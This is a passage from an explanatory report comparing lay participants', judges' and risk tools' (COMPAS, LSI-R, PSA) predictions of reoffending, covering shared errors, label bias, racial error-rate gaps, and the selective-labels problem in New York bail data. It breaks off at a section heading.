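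On either version, people and COMPAS shared far more errors than they would have if their errors were independent. With 1,000 defendants, the sampling error on the joint share is about ±2.5 percentage points, well below the gap between 18.5% and 11.5%. In Tan and colleagues' counts, the participants were wrong about 54% of the defendants for whom COMPAS was wrong and about 25% of those for whom it was right. If they had been reviewing COMPAS's predictions, they would have disagreed with a little under half of its mistakes.

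Although the participants and COMPAS were equally accurate, they disagreed about nearly a third of the defendants, and neither had a clear advantage in those cases. In the arithmetic version, the participants' majority prediction was right in 163 disagreements and COMPAS in 145. In 308 coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three.

Random answering by the participants doesn't explain much of this disagreement. Tan and colleagues divided the number of yes votes by two to get a score on the same scale as COMPAS. Two separate groups of participants read the same facts, except that only one group was told the defendants' race. The two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.52 or 0.53 with COMPAS. These are correlations between scores, not between errors.

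Individual participants' answers were noisier than the majority's. Tan and colleagues report that, on average, 80% of the people who judged a defendant gave the same answer, so one person departed from the majority about one time in five. If these departures were random, a single participant would be right 60% of the time, close to the actual 62%, and the error correlation with COMPAS would be about 0.18, compared with 0.31 for the majority. Despite the lower correlation, a single participant would not be a better reviewer of COMPAS's predictions, because they would disagree with about 167 of its 348 mistakes, almost the same number as the majority, but also with 217 of its correct predictions, compared with 145 for the majority.

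### Caution and cut-offs

People may answer yes out of caution, without believing that reoffending is more likely than not. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), lay participants estimated the likelihood of rearrest as a percentage and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. They often answered yes even when their estimate was well below 50%. Dressel and Farid asked only for yes or no, so some of the errors in their data may reflect a low cut-off for answering yes rather than a poor estimate of risk.

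The participants leaned towards predicting reoffending. According to Tan and colleagues, those not told the defendants' race correctly identified 68% of the people who reoffended and 64% of those who did not. The figures for COMPAS were 62% and 69%. With a base rate of 48%, this means that the participants flagged about 51% of defendants and COMPAS about 46%. That difference alone would produce disagreement about only 5% of defendants, so most of the disagreement must come from the two ranking people differently.

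### Whether the disagreements were useful

Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether a court could use these differences to make better predictions. We can use the error rates in their appendix to run a first version of the test for added information, which checks whether the human prediction helps predict the outcome among people with the same rating from the tool.

Of the people COMPAS rated high risk, 63% reoffended overall, compared with 41% of those the participants rated low risk. Of the people COMPAS rated low risk, 33% reoffended overall, compared with 46% of those the participants predicted would reoffend. The participants' predictions therefore contained information missing from COMPAS's high or low rating, even though the correlation between their errors and those of COMPAS was well above zero.

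That information did little to improve yes-or-no predictions. Fewer than half of the people in either group on which COMPAS and the participants disagreed reoffended, so the best guess for all of them was no reoffending. A court that predicted reoffending only when COMPAS and the participants both did would have been correct for 66% to 68% of defendants, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS alone, but it would have missed more reoffenders.

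These comparisons use only the high or low rating. Tan and colleagues used the full scores in several models that combined the COMPAS score with the participants' score. The simplest were weighted averages of the two, with weights fitted to the data. Others were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Some of the forests predicted reoffending directly from the two scores, the facts about the defendant, and the sex, age and race of the participants. Others predicted which of the two scores would be right and then used that score's prediction.

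The team fitted each model on 80% of the cases, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. They did this for all defendants, then for only those on whom COMPAS and the participants disagreed. The table shows the average AUCs, using data from the participants who did not know the defendants' race.

| Basis of the prediction | Disputed cases | All defendants |
|---|---|---|
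| COMPAS score | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Participants' score | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Facts about the defendant | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Facts and participants' score | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| A random choice between COMPAS and the participants | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Best combination of COMPAS and the participants | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The best result on the disputed cases was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across splits. A model that left COMPAS out reached 0.59. The corresponding referee model reached 0.56, about the same as choosing between the scores at random.

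COMPAS's AUC of 0.49 on these cases largely reflects how Tan and colleagues selected them, rather than a failure of COMPAS. When two parties are about equally accurate overall, each is right in about half of their disagreements. Removing the cases in which they agree also removes most of the easy ones.

For all defendants, a weighted average of the COMPAS and human scores reached 0.74. Tan and colleagues calculated that always picking the better score for each defendant would give 0.85. This improvement was possible because COMPAS and the participants were both wrong about only 18.9% of defendants, but the fitted models achieved very little of it.

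They offered four explanations for the small gain:

- The outcome data are noisy, because an arrest record is only a stand-in for what a person did.
- The participants were not experts.
- Reoffending may be inherently hard to predict, or the facts in the data may be too few.
- The sample was small.

The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 320 disputed cases, each test has only about 64, so differences of one or two hundredths between models on those cases are not meaningful. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of disputed cases, giving 32% of the 1,000 defendants in one place and 340 people in another, while its counts by race add up to 314.

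The third explanation could mean that luck decides who reoffends or that the descriptions leave out relevant facts. The difference matters to courts because a judge who has the missing facts might correct some of the shared errors, but no reviewer can do much about errors caused by luck. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished the defendants whom both people and the tool misjudged from the others. That result fits both possibilities, because their data contained only the few facts in the descriptions.

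### Votes are not probabilities

When participants disagree about a defendant, the size of the majority might indicate how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Bansak tested whether the share of participants who predicted reoffending could serve as a probability. If it could, about 90% of the defendants with 18 yes votes out of 20 would reoffend.

The shares of participants who answered yes were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match the actual rates of reoffending. Too many were close to 0% or 100%. This can happen when everyone reads the same description. If each of 20 people thinks that a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 may answer yes, which makes the share 100% even though none of them was certain.

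Bansak measured the resulting loss with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and the participants' vote shares scored 0.240. Forecasting 48% for every defendant, without using any facts about them, would have scored 0.250. Two statistical models given the same seven facts as the participants scored clearly better, although their advantage in plain accuracy was less certain.

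Bansak acknowledged that Dressel and Farid had never claimed that the vote shares were probabilities. Poor calibration does not change the joint table, which needs only yes-or-no predictions. But it makes the votes a weak guide to whether to trust the people or COMPAS when they disagree. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that weighted averages of the vote score and the COMPAS score had AUCs of about 0.5, roughly chance, on the disputed cases.

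### Feedback, base rates and extra facts

Holsinger and colleagues argued that Dressel and Farid had made the task too easy for people. The descriptions contained almost nothing except facts that predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick these out from a large file. The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so the experiment trained them as it went along. They received $1 for taking part and another $5 if their accuracy exceeded 65%, which might have encouraged some to look up the main predictors. (Holsinger and colleagues conceded that this might seem like quite a leap.)

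Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the first two objections by repeating the experiment under different conditions. They recruited 645 people on Mechanical Turk, who each made 50 predictions, for a total of 32,250. Participants chose a percentage from a 30-point scale, which left out 50% so that every answer could also count as a yes or a no. They earned more the closer their percentages came to the outcomes.

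The team used four datasets. The first is the one Dressel and Farid used, and the second contains the same people but counts only violent crime.

| Dataset | Cases | Recorded outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, any crime | 1,000 | New arrest | 48% |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 1,000 | New arrest for a violent crime | 11% |
| LSI-R, a midwestern state | 311 | New arrest | 29% |
| LSI-R, a southwestern state | 1,954 | Return to prison | 9% |

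In every experiment, participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. For the two LSI-R datasets, they were also randomly assigned to read a short or a long description. The short one gave age, sex and the number of past arrests. The long one gave age and sex, followed by a sentence on each of the ten areas the LSI-R covers (for example, a sentence about a drinking problem that interferes with work).

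The earlier result held up on the original data. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted to the same facts. The figure with feedback covers only participants' last ten answers, after most of the learning. Holsinger and colleagues' objection to feedback was fair in principle, but feedback made a difference of only about two points in the case they were criticising.

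Feedback mattered much more when reoffending was rare. For violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while the participants were right 60% of the time without feedback and 83% with it. The participants predicted far too much violence, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them that the base rate was 11%. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time, much more often than the participants were without feedback.

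Lin and colleagues did not measure how often the participants and COMPAS erred on the same case, but their accuracy figures limit how often the participants could have been right when the two disagreed. Without feedback, the participants were wrong in 40% of cases and COMPAS in 11%. Even if they never erred on the same case, only the participants would have been right in 11% of cases and only COMPAS in 40%, so COMPAS must have been right in at least 78% of the disagreements. With feedback, the same calculation gives at least 61%. On the original data, by comparison, each side was right in about half of the disagreements.

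Much of this problem comes from the cut-off. People who overestimate everyone's risk can still rank defendants correctly, and a court could correct for the overestimate by raising the cut-off. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings, using the participants who had received no feedback. With short descriptions, people generally ranked defendants about as well as the statistical models did. With longer descriptions, they did worse than the models, which used the additional facts when the participants mostly did not.

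The difference was large in the southwestern data. Lin and colleagues measured what share of the reoffenders were in the half of the people judged riskiest. A random half would contain 50%. The half that participants judged riskiest after reading the longer descriptions contained 58%, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the statistical model. In the midwestern data, the figures were 57%, 62% and 66%.

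The model's performance shows that the longer descriptions contained useful information, but this information hardly improved the participants' rankings. Similarly, a judge's private information can help correct a tool's errors only if the judge recognises which facts matter and gives them suitable weight.

The experiment was still not strictly a test of private information, because the LSI-R score already included the extra facts. The longer descriptions did little harm to people's predictions, but every sentence in them concerned a known risk factor, so they left out the irrelevant and distracting material that Holsinger and colleagues had in mind. Lin and colleagues suggested that future experiments add material with no bearing on risk.

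### From online participants to judges

Dressel and Farid disputed that feedback makes their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argued that judges, prosecutors, parole boards and probation officers accumulate a lot of information about people over the years. On this view, feedback gives lay participants a small substitute for professional experience.

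The analogy is weak for judges who never learn what happened to the people they released or sentenced. They can become more confident or consistent with experience and still tend to overestimate risk. The analogy is stronger for probation officers, who meet the same people repeatedly and hear about at least some of their new arrests.

The participants may not all have been novices. Dressel and Farid assumed that the participants had little or no experience of criminal justice but, according to Holsinger and colleagues, never asked them. The task's advertised title, "Predicting Crime", could have attracted people with some knowledge of the subject. However, professional experience may not be a great advantage. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did.

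Access to facts is a bigger difference. The participants read only seven facts from the defendant's record, while COMPAS also drew on the defendant's questionnaire, although Holsinger and colleagues note that only a fairly small part of its 137 questions affects the risk score. The participants therefore had less information than COMPAS used. A judge may have more, such as that the defendant started a job last week or threatened a witness, and no participant could have used such a fact to spot a mistake by COMPAS.

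The joint table from Broward County is best read as a baseline for what human review adds when the reviewer has no new facts. When people and COMPAS relied on overlapping information, they disagreed about 31% or 32% of the defendants, and even the best way of combining their predictions raised AUC by only 0.02 or 0.03. If a judge adds more than that, the extra value has to come from expertise or from facts outside the descriptions. The experiment cannot show how large that extra value would be, or whether a judge's additional impressions would do more harm than good.

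The artificial setting makes errors easier to measure. Dressel and Farid's participants only predicted reoffending, while judges also consider retribution and deterrence. The researchers also had a recorded outcome for all 1,000 defendants, so the participants' predictions created no selective labels.

The same setting removes the serious consequences of a mistake. A participant who wrongly predicted that a defendant would not reoffend could at most miss a $5 bonus. A judge who makes that mistake may have released someone who goes on to injure another person, and may become more cautious as a result. The judge would then flag more people as likely to reoffend, which would change the mix of false positives and false negatives among the mistakes the judge shares with the tool.

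Tan and colleagues recommended collecting judges' predictions in real cases and recording what additional information each judge used. Researchers could then separate disagreements that arose from this information from those that arose because the judge weighed the same record differently.

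## Shared facts, shared records and shared labels

COMPAS and the online participants were both wrong about nearly one in five of the 1,000 Broward defendants. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about only 11.5%. The excess could arise because people and tools rely on the same few facts or the same faulty records. The outcome data may also be wrong, so that two correct predictions were counted as errors. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen what these defendants did. A well-informed judge could correct only some of these mistakes.

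### Prior offences and age

Dressel and Farid also built a formula that predicts reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS from only two facts. Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, lists these as age and total number of previous convictions. A formula using all seven facts that the participants read was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, so the other five facts added very little accuracy.

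COMPAS's maker, equivant, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It objected that the risk score has only six inputs, because most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs instead. This makes the result less surprising, since the two-fact formula then replaces six inputs rather than 137. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested the formula on the same data, which can make a formula look more accurate than it is. That danger is small for a formula with so few numbers to adjust, although only a test in another county could show whether it works elsewhere.

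Two formulas can be equally accurate and still be wrong about different people. Tan and colleagues therefore trained models to predict the COMPAS score and the participants' score from the facts in the data, to see what drives each one. The number of prior offences mattered most for both scores, and age came second. The participants gave more weight than COMPAS to prior offences and to the seriousness of the charge, and about the same weight to age.

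Age and prior offences also separate reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the easy cases, which COMPAS and the participants both predicted correctly. The reoffenders in this group averaged 30 years of age and 7.9 prior offences, while the non-reoffenders averaged 41 years and 0.34 prior offences.

The trouble comes with people who don't fit their record. A formula from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, can illustrate this. They chose its numbers to approximate the relationship between age, past arrests and new arrests among 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. Without its term for neighbourhood, the formula is:

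log-odds of a new offence = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2

A 40-year-old man with five past arrests has log-odds of 1.1, or a 75% chance of a new offence. A 20-year-old woman with no past arrests has log-odds of −1.2, or a 23% chance. A tool with a cut-off at 50% flags the man and clears the woman, and a person who reads only their ages and records will probably do the same.

If the formula is accurate, 25 of every 100 such men will not reoffend, and the tool and the human will be wrong about all 25. Some of these men may have collected all five arrests in their twenties and stopped offending ten years ago, but a count of arrests doesn't show when they happened. The tool and the human will also be wrong about the 23 of every 100 such women who do reoffend. One of these women may have just joined a group that steals cars, which her empty record doesn't show.

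The participants in the Broward study did not know when the man's arrests took place or who the woman's friends were, but a judge who knows these facts could correct these errors. COMPAS includes questions about criminal associates, so it might also avoid the error about the woman.

COMPAS and the participants relied only partly on the same facts, because they weighed them differently. Tan and colleagues found that defendants whom COMPAS rated high and the participants rated low typically had no prior offences. Those whom COMPAS rated low and the participants rated high typically had two to five and, according to most of the paper, were over 32, though one passage describes them as under 32. This pattern fits with the participants giving more weight to criminal history. The difference gave neither side an advantage, since people with the same age and record appeared among both the right and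 the wrong predictions.

### Wrong entries

A mistake in a criminal record can distort a judge's decision and a tool's score in the same way. Suppose a clerk records a missed hearing for a defendant who was in hospital that day. The PSA counts it towards the failure-to-appear score, and the judge sees it in the file and concludes that the defendant is unreliable. Neither the formula nor the judge's reasoning is at fault. The defence lawyer may know about the hospital stay and can tell the judge, so a hearing offers some protection that the formula does not.

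The Broward data contain related mistakes. ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to court records by name and date of birth, which were wrong in some records. In a random sample of 400 cases, it found that 3.75% of the matches were incorrect, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. This figure covers only mistaken identity, not wrong charges or missing convictions in records matched to the right person.

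Wrong matches can make two correct predictions look like a joint error. If COMPAS and the participants both correctly expected a man not to reoffend, someone else's arrest recorded under his name would make both look wrong. At a rate of 3.75%, about 38 of the 1,000 defendants would have a wrong match. If half of these matches reversed the recorded outcome, and both predictions were actually right in half of those cases, wrong matches would account for about 10 joint errors. By comparison, there were about 70 more joint errors than would be expected if the errors were independent.

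Wrong matches could also have reduced the overlap between the participants' mistakes and those of COMPAS. ProPublica compiled defendants' earlier offences from the same matched records, and the participants read descriptions based on that information. The county had produced the COMPAS scores before then, so a wrong match could have misled the participants about a defendant's past without affecting COMPAS.

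Staff also make mistakes when they fill in a tool's questions. Researchers usually study these mistakes by having two trained raters assess the same people and measuring how closely their results agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset* (Räz, 2024) reports that such studies are rare. A review of 53 publications on US risk assessment tools found only two that measured inter-rater reliability, and Räz found no such study of COMPAS. The time required may be part of the reason, because one COMPAS assessment takes between 10 minutes and an hour and a reliability study needs two for each person.

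Räz used a simulation instead. He added a controlled amount of random error to the facts about each person in the Broward data and compared a model's predictions before and after. The altered data represent what a second rater who makes mistakes might record. He wanted to know whether the same amount of error changes predictions more for white people or for everyone else.

The answer depended on the measure of agreement. A common one, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

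kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is higher when both raters give most people the same answer. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of people in each of two groups, but each flags half of the first group and a fifth of the second. Chance agreement is 50% in the first group and 68% in the second, so kappa is 0.80 in the first and 0.69 in the second. An adjusted kappa that ignores how many people the raters flag is 0.80 in both.

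Räz found that predictions were mostly less reliable for white people under kappa and for non-white people under the adjusted measure. Much of this difference comes from the correction for chance, because the model flagged non-white people more often.

The simulation shows how input errors could affect scores, but the errors are artificial, so it can't show how many mistakes staff make. Räz also didn't study whether a judge would share those mistakes. A judge who questions the defendant separately may notice a wrong answer, but one who relies on a report by the officer who filled in the tool is much less likely to.

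### Arrests and offences

Even a perfect record of arrests would not show exactly who offended, because police never learn about some crimes and arrest some innocent people. ProPublica counted a new charge as reoffending if it led to a jail booking, even without a conviction. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date.

Errors of this kind matter most when they follow a pattern. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even when the amount of speeding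 was the same.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this bias can make extra information harmful. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. One lives where police catch one offence in five, which suggests about ten offences. The other lives where police catch one in ten, which suggests about twenty. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person from the more heavily policed area will probably offend less in future.

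People who offend in heavily policed areas are more likely to be caught, so living there can predict a new arrest even among people with the same number of past arrests. In that case, adding neighbourhood to a tool trained on arrests improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that, among people who are alike on the tool's other facts, a new fact is harmful if it is associated with more arrests but with fewer offences or no difference in offending. Their proof assumes that the new fact has a linear effect on the prediction. If arrests differ from offences only by random noise, extra information still helps on average.

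They also tested the idea on the 25,918 felony cases. The arrests were real, but nobody had recorded actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Their work therefore shows when label bias would make a fact harmful, but does not measure how large the bias is in that county.

A judge can make the same mistake by treating a rough neighbourhood as a warning sign. Later arrests will seem to prove the judge right, and a study that uses arrests as its outcome will count the judge's prediction as correct. The study can therefore miss an error that the judge and the tool share.

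A court releases 1,000 defendants. Of these, 100 live in a heavily patrolled area and commit no crime in the next two years, but police arrest each of them on a charge that prosecutors later drop. All 100 have past arrests of the same kind, so the tool and the human both predict that they will reoffend. For the other 900, the arrest record matches what they did. The tool and the human are each wrong for 270 of these 900 and both wrong for 81, the number expected if their errors were independent.

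| | Judged by arrests | Judged by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 73% | 63% |
| Human's accuracy | 73% | 63% |
| Both wrong | 8.1% | 18.1% |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The human and the tool share 100 errors that the arrest data count as correct predictions, so the human looks like a nearly independent check on the tool when both are judged by arrests. The same thing happens in reverse with people who have clean records and commit crimes that police never discover.

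Now suppose the human realises that the 100 arrest records reflect heavy patrols and predicts that none of these people will reoffend. The human's true accuracy rises to 73%, but accuracy measured by arrests falls to 63%. Researchers who relied on arrests would conclude that overruling the tool had made the human less accurate, when the human had corrected the tool's most serious fault.

### Error rates by race

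Label bias and shared facts can both produce errors that differ between groups. The table compares COMPAS's error rates in ProPublica's full data with those Tan and colleagues give for the sample of 1,000. False positive rates are shares of the people with no new arrest, and false negative rates of those who reoffended.

| | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
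|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, full data | 45% | 23% | 28% | 48% |
| COMPAS, sample | 39% | 31% | 26% | 40% |
| Participants not told race | 45% | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| Participants told race | 41% | 32% | 30% | 41% |

The participants who didn't know the defendants' race wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, as COMPAS did. They also missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones.

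The exact figures for the sample are doubtful. Tan and colleagues report that COMPAS identified 62% of all reoffenders, but their figures by race average to about 66% if the sample had the same racial mix of reoffenders as the full data. For participants not told race, they report 68% overall, but the same calculation gives about 65%. The direction of the gap is more certain because it is the same in every row. O'Malley's notes from a talk by Dressel also describe people and machines overpredicting reoffending for Black defendants and underpredicting it for white ones.

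Tan and colleagues also looked at the cases that COMPAS and the participants both got right, since similar error rates could come from mistakes about different people. Among people who reoffended, both were right more often about Black defendants than white defendants, while among those who did not reoffend, both were right more often about white defendants. A reviewer who sees only the same short record is therefore a weak safeguard for Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flags as likely to reoffend.

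Criminal history can produce this pattern without any information about race. In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel explains that Black people in the United States are more likely to have prior crimes on their record, so tools more often rate them medium or high risk. That raises their false positive rate. The two-fact formula supports her explanation, since Chicago Policy Review reports that the formula also showed almost the same bias as COMPAS.

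The LSI-R, another risk assessment tool, showed a similar gap to COMPAS in a 2006 study cited by ProPublica. Among 532 men in a work-release programme, the LSI-R wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

Researchers disagree about what unequal error rates prove. Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing out that its predictions were correct at about the same rate for Black and white defendants. Among the people it flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A judge can therefore interpret a high score in roughly the same way for defendants of either race.

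In its reply to the company, ProPublica argued that this is the view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals see things very differently. Black defendants were more likely to receive a medium or high score even after ProPublica adjusted for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. But ProPublica did not adjust for other things COMPAS measures, such as drug involvement and criminal associates.

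Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' figures can be right. She calls a score "test-fair" if people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending whatever their group, and found that COMPAS came close to this standard. She then derived an equation that links the error rates to the base rate:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

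Here p is the share of the group who reoffend and v is the share of flagged people who reoffend. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With v at 63% and a false negative rate of 28%, the equation gives Black defendants a false positive rate of 44% (the observed 45% differs only because of rounding). If white defendants had the same v and the same false negative rate, their false positive rate would be 27%. The difference of 17 percentage points would come entirely from the base rates. Unequal false positive rates alone therefore can't show that a tool or a person treated race as a sign of danger.

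The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy of jailing everyone rated high-risk and nobody rated low-risk. Under it, a Black defendant who would not reoffend would be about 1.9 times as likely to be jailed as a white defendant who would not. She also found that the difference in false positive rates persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of prior offences, so differences in criminal history can't explain all of it. In her view, fairness is a social and ethical concept, and a tool without predictive bias may still have unfair effects.

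Her equation works with any definition of reoffending, but the base rates she put into it come from arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object to this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, writing that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. If the difference in arrest rates comes partly from policing, a score that predicts arrest equally well for both groups may overstate how likely Black defendants are to commit new crimes.

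Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim, based on a causal analysis of ProPublica's data, that models such as COMPAS worsen the bias in the records. They call these data the tool's training data, but ProPublica obtained scores that the finished tool had already produced in one county, Broward. The data can show what a new model would learn from that county's records, but they are much weaker evidence about how Northpointe developed COMPAS.

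Another fault in the data affects the figures Northpointe relied on. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake that inflated the two-year reoffending rate. Correcting it by applying a cut-off to the date of the COMPAS assessment reduced the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates and overall accuracy changed little. If they had stayed exactly the same, the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended would have fallen from 61% to about 52%.

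### Luck, and how to recognise it

Shared facts, wrong entries in records and biased labels can all lead humans and tools to make the same mistakes, but so can unpredictability. The 25 men in the earlier example who didn't reoffend may have had nothing in common except good luck.

Tan and colleagues argued that humans and the tool made the same errors in Broward because both relied too much on prior offences and age. But the lack of any pattern in these cases is equally consistent with chance, because chance events happen to people with all kinds of records.

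More facts about the same people would help to settle the question. If the 25 men who stopped offending have steady jobs and the other 75 don't, the original errors came from missing information. Lin and colleagues found that statistical models ranked defendants better with the longer descriptions, so at least some of what looks like luck in a seven-fact description is predictable. If the added facts don't separate the men, we learn less, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong facts.

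Each of the other causes needs its own check:

| Possible cause | What to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | Additional facts about people with the same age and record | The new facts predict which of them reoffend |
| Wrong entries | Fingerprint or file checks on a sample from all four groups in the joint table | Mistakes are more common among joint errors |
| Biased labels | Evidence of offending that doesn't depend on police, such as surveys | People who behave alike have different arrest rates |
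| Luck | All of the above | Joint errors remain, and no new fact predicts them |

The check for wrong entries must include cases where the prediction seems correct, since a false arrest can make a wrong prediction look right. For the same reason, a survey of offending should include people with no new arrest. However, people may conceal crimes in surveys, and some groups may conceal more than others.

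No test detects luck directly, so luck is only what the other checks leave unexplained. How much of the error is due to luck also depends on when someone makes the prediction. Nobody at a bail hearing can foresee a quarrel that leads to an assault six months after release, but a probation officer who meets the person the day before the assault may foresee it.

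## Court records of judges deciding without a score

Participants in the online experiments saw only a short description of each defendant. A judge sees the defendant in person, so court records should be a better place to look for useful private information. New York City's courts alone made about 150,000 release decisions a year between 2008 and 2013. Researchers can calculate a risk score for each defendant afterwards and compare it with the judge's decision, but they can't fill in the joint table of errors directly.

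### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge cares only about whether the defendant will come back to court. Release then amounts to a prediction that the defendant will appear, and detention to a prediction that they won't. Adding the tool's prediction gives four groups:

| Tool's call | Judge's decision | Who was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Release | Both or neither, and the record shows which |
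| High risk | Release | One of them, and the record shows which |
| Low risk | Detain | One of them, but nobody knows which |
| High risk | Detain | Both or neither, but nobody knows which |

Court records show whether defendants return to court only when judges release them. Researchers can therefore identify defendants whom both the judge and the tool wrongly trusted, but not defendants who were jailed because the judge, like the tool, wrongly expected them to miss court. This is called the selective labels problem.

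Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts can make judges look too harsh. Suppose two 22-year-old men have the same charge and the same record. The judge releases one, whose employer has come to court to vouch for him, and jails the other, who has just said that he won't be back. The assumption gives both men the same chance of appearing. If the judge's private information is good, this overstates the detained man's chance and makes the judge look too harsh for jailing him. If the judge was reacting to something irrelevant, such as untidy clothes, the assumption does no harm. Researchers who make this assumption are therefore treating private information as worthless before they have tested whether it is.

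### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Comparing judges who hear similar cases but release different shares of defendants fills in some of the missing outcomes. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, compare cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. Within these groups, chance largely decides which judge hears which case. They checked this by testing whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, put the gap in release rates between the most and least lenient fifths of New York City judges at nearly 25 percentage points.

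Here is a hypothetical calculation for defendants who all have the same recorded facts:

1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100, and 18 of those 90 miss a hearing.
2. The other 10 might all have appeared or all have missed a hearing. Releasing all 100 would therefore have led to between 18 and 28 missed hearings.
3. A strict judge hears cases from the same pool and releases only 60 of every 100, of whom 9 miss a hearing.
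4. The range of 18 to 28 applies to the strict judge's defendants too, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 detainees would have missed a hearing. That is between 23% and 48%.

Without the lenient judges, the range for those 40 people would run from 0% to 100%. With them, the joint table for the strict judge and a tool is partly complete:

| | If the tool rates all 100 low risk | If the tool rates all 100 high risk |
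|---|---|---|
| Both right | 51 | 9–19 |
| Only the tool right | 21–31 | 9 |
| Only the judge right | 9–19 | 51 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 21–31 |

The calculation assumes that the judges are assigned defendants from the same pool and affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining them. A judge who persuades defendants to turn up for court by sternly warning them would break the second assumption. The method also provides little information about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain.

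In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all Black and all white defendants in New York City, including those in jail. They attributed two-thirds of the racial difference in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, rather than to differences in risk.

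### Bail in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this kind. Its data cover arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig, who used the same data, count 1,460,462 cases, of which 758,027 needed a release decision. In most of the others, the police had issued a ticket to appear or the case had ended at the first hearing.

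Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the outcomes of released defendants, using only facts that judges had at the bail hearing. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the mistakes of the ones before it. It mainly predicted failure to appear in court, which the paper often calls "crime".

They then compared the model's choices with the judges'. They used the differences in leniency between judges to fill in missing outcomes (as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain). For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they ran the comparison under several assumptions about how private information had influenced the judges.

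In these simulations, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities would have fallen as well. These maximum gains assume that judges have no say. The model was also fitted to hundreds of thousands of cases from one city, so a court shouldn't expect the same gains from a nine-factor checklist such as the PSA.

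The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The model was trained on people whom judges had released, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe its forecasts as well calibrated, so roughly 75% of the higher-risk people whom judges released got into trouble. It is therefore unlikely that the judges had seen something reassuring about these people.

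Strict judges made a related mistake. The extra defendants they jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk. If these judges had ranked defendants by risk and simply used a lower threshold for jailing them, the extra detainees would have been the next most dangerous.

Many of the mistakes involved the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The PSA and the COMPAS violence scale give the current charge little or no weight, so this mistake probably adds to the cases that only the tool gets right. Those cases are a reason to give the judge the score, but they don't help the judge correct the tool's mistakes.

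### A model of the judges

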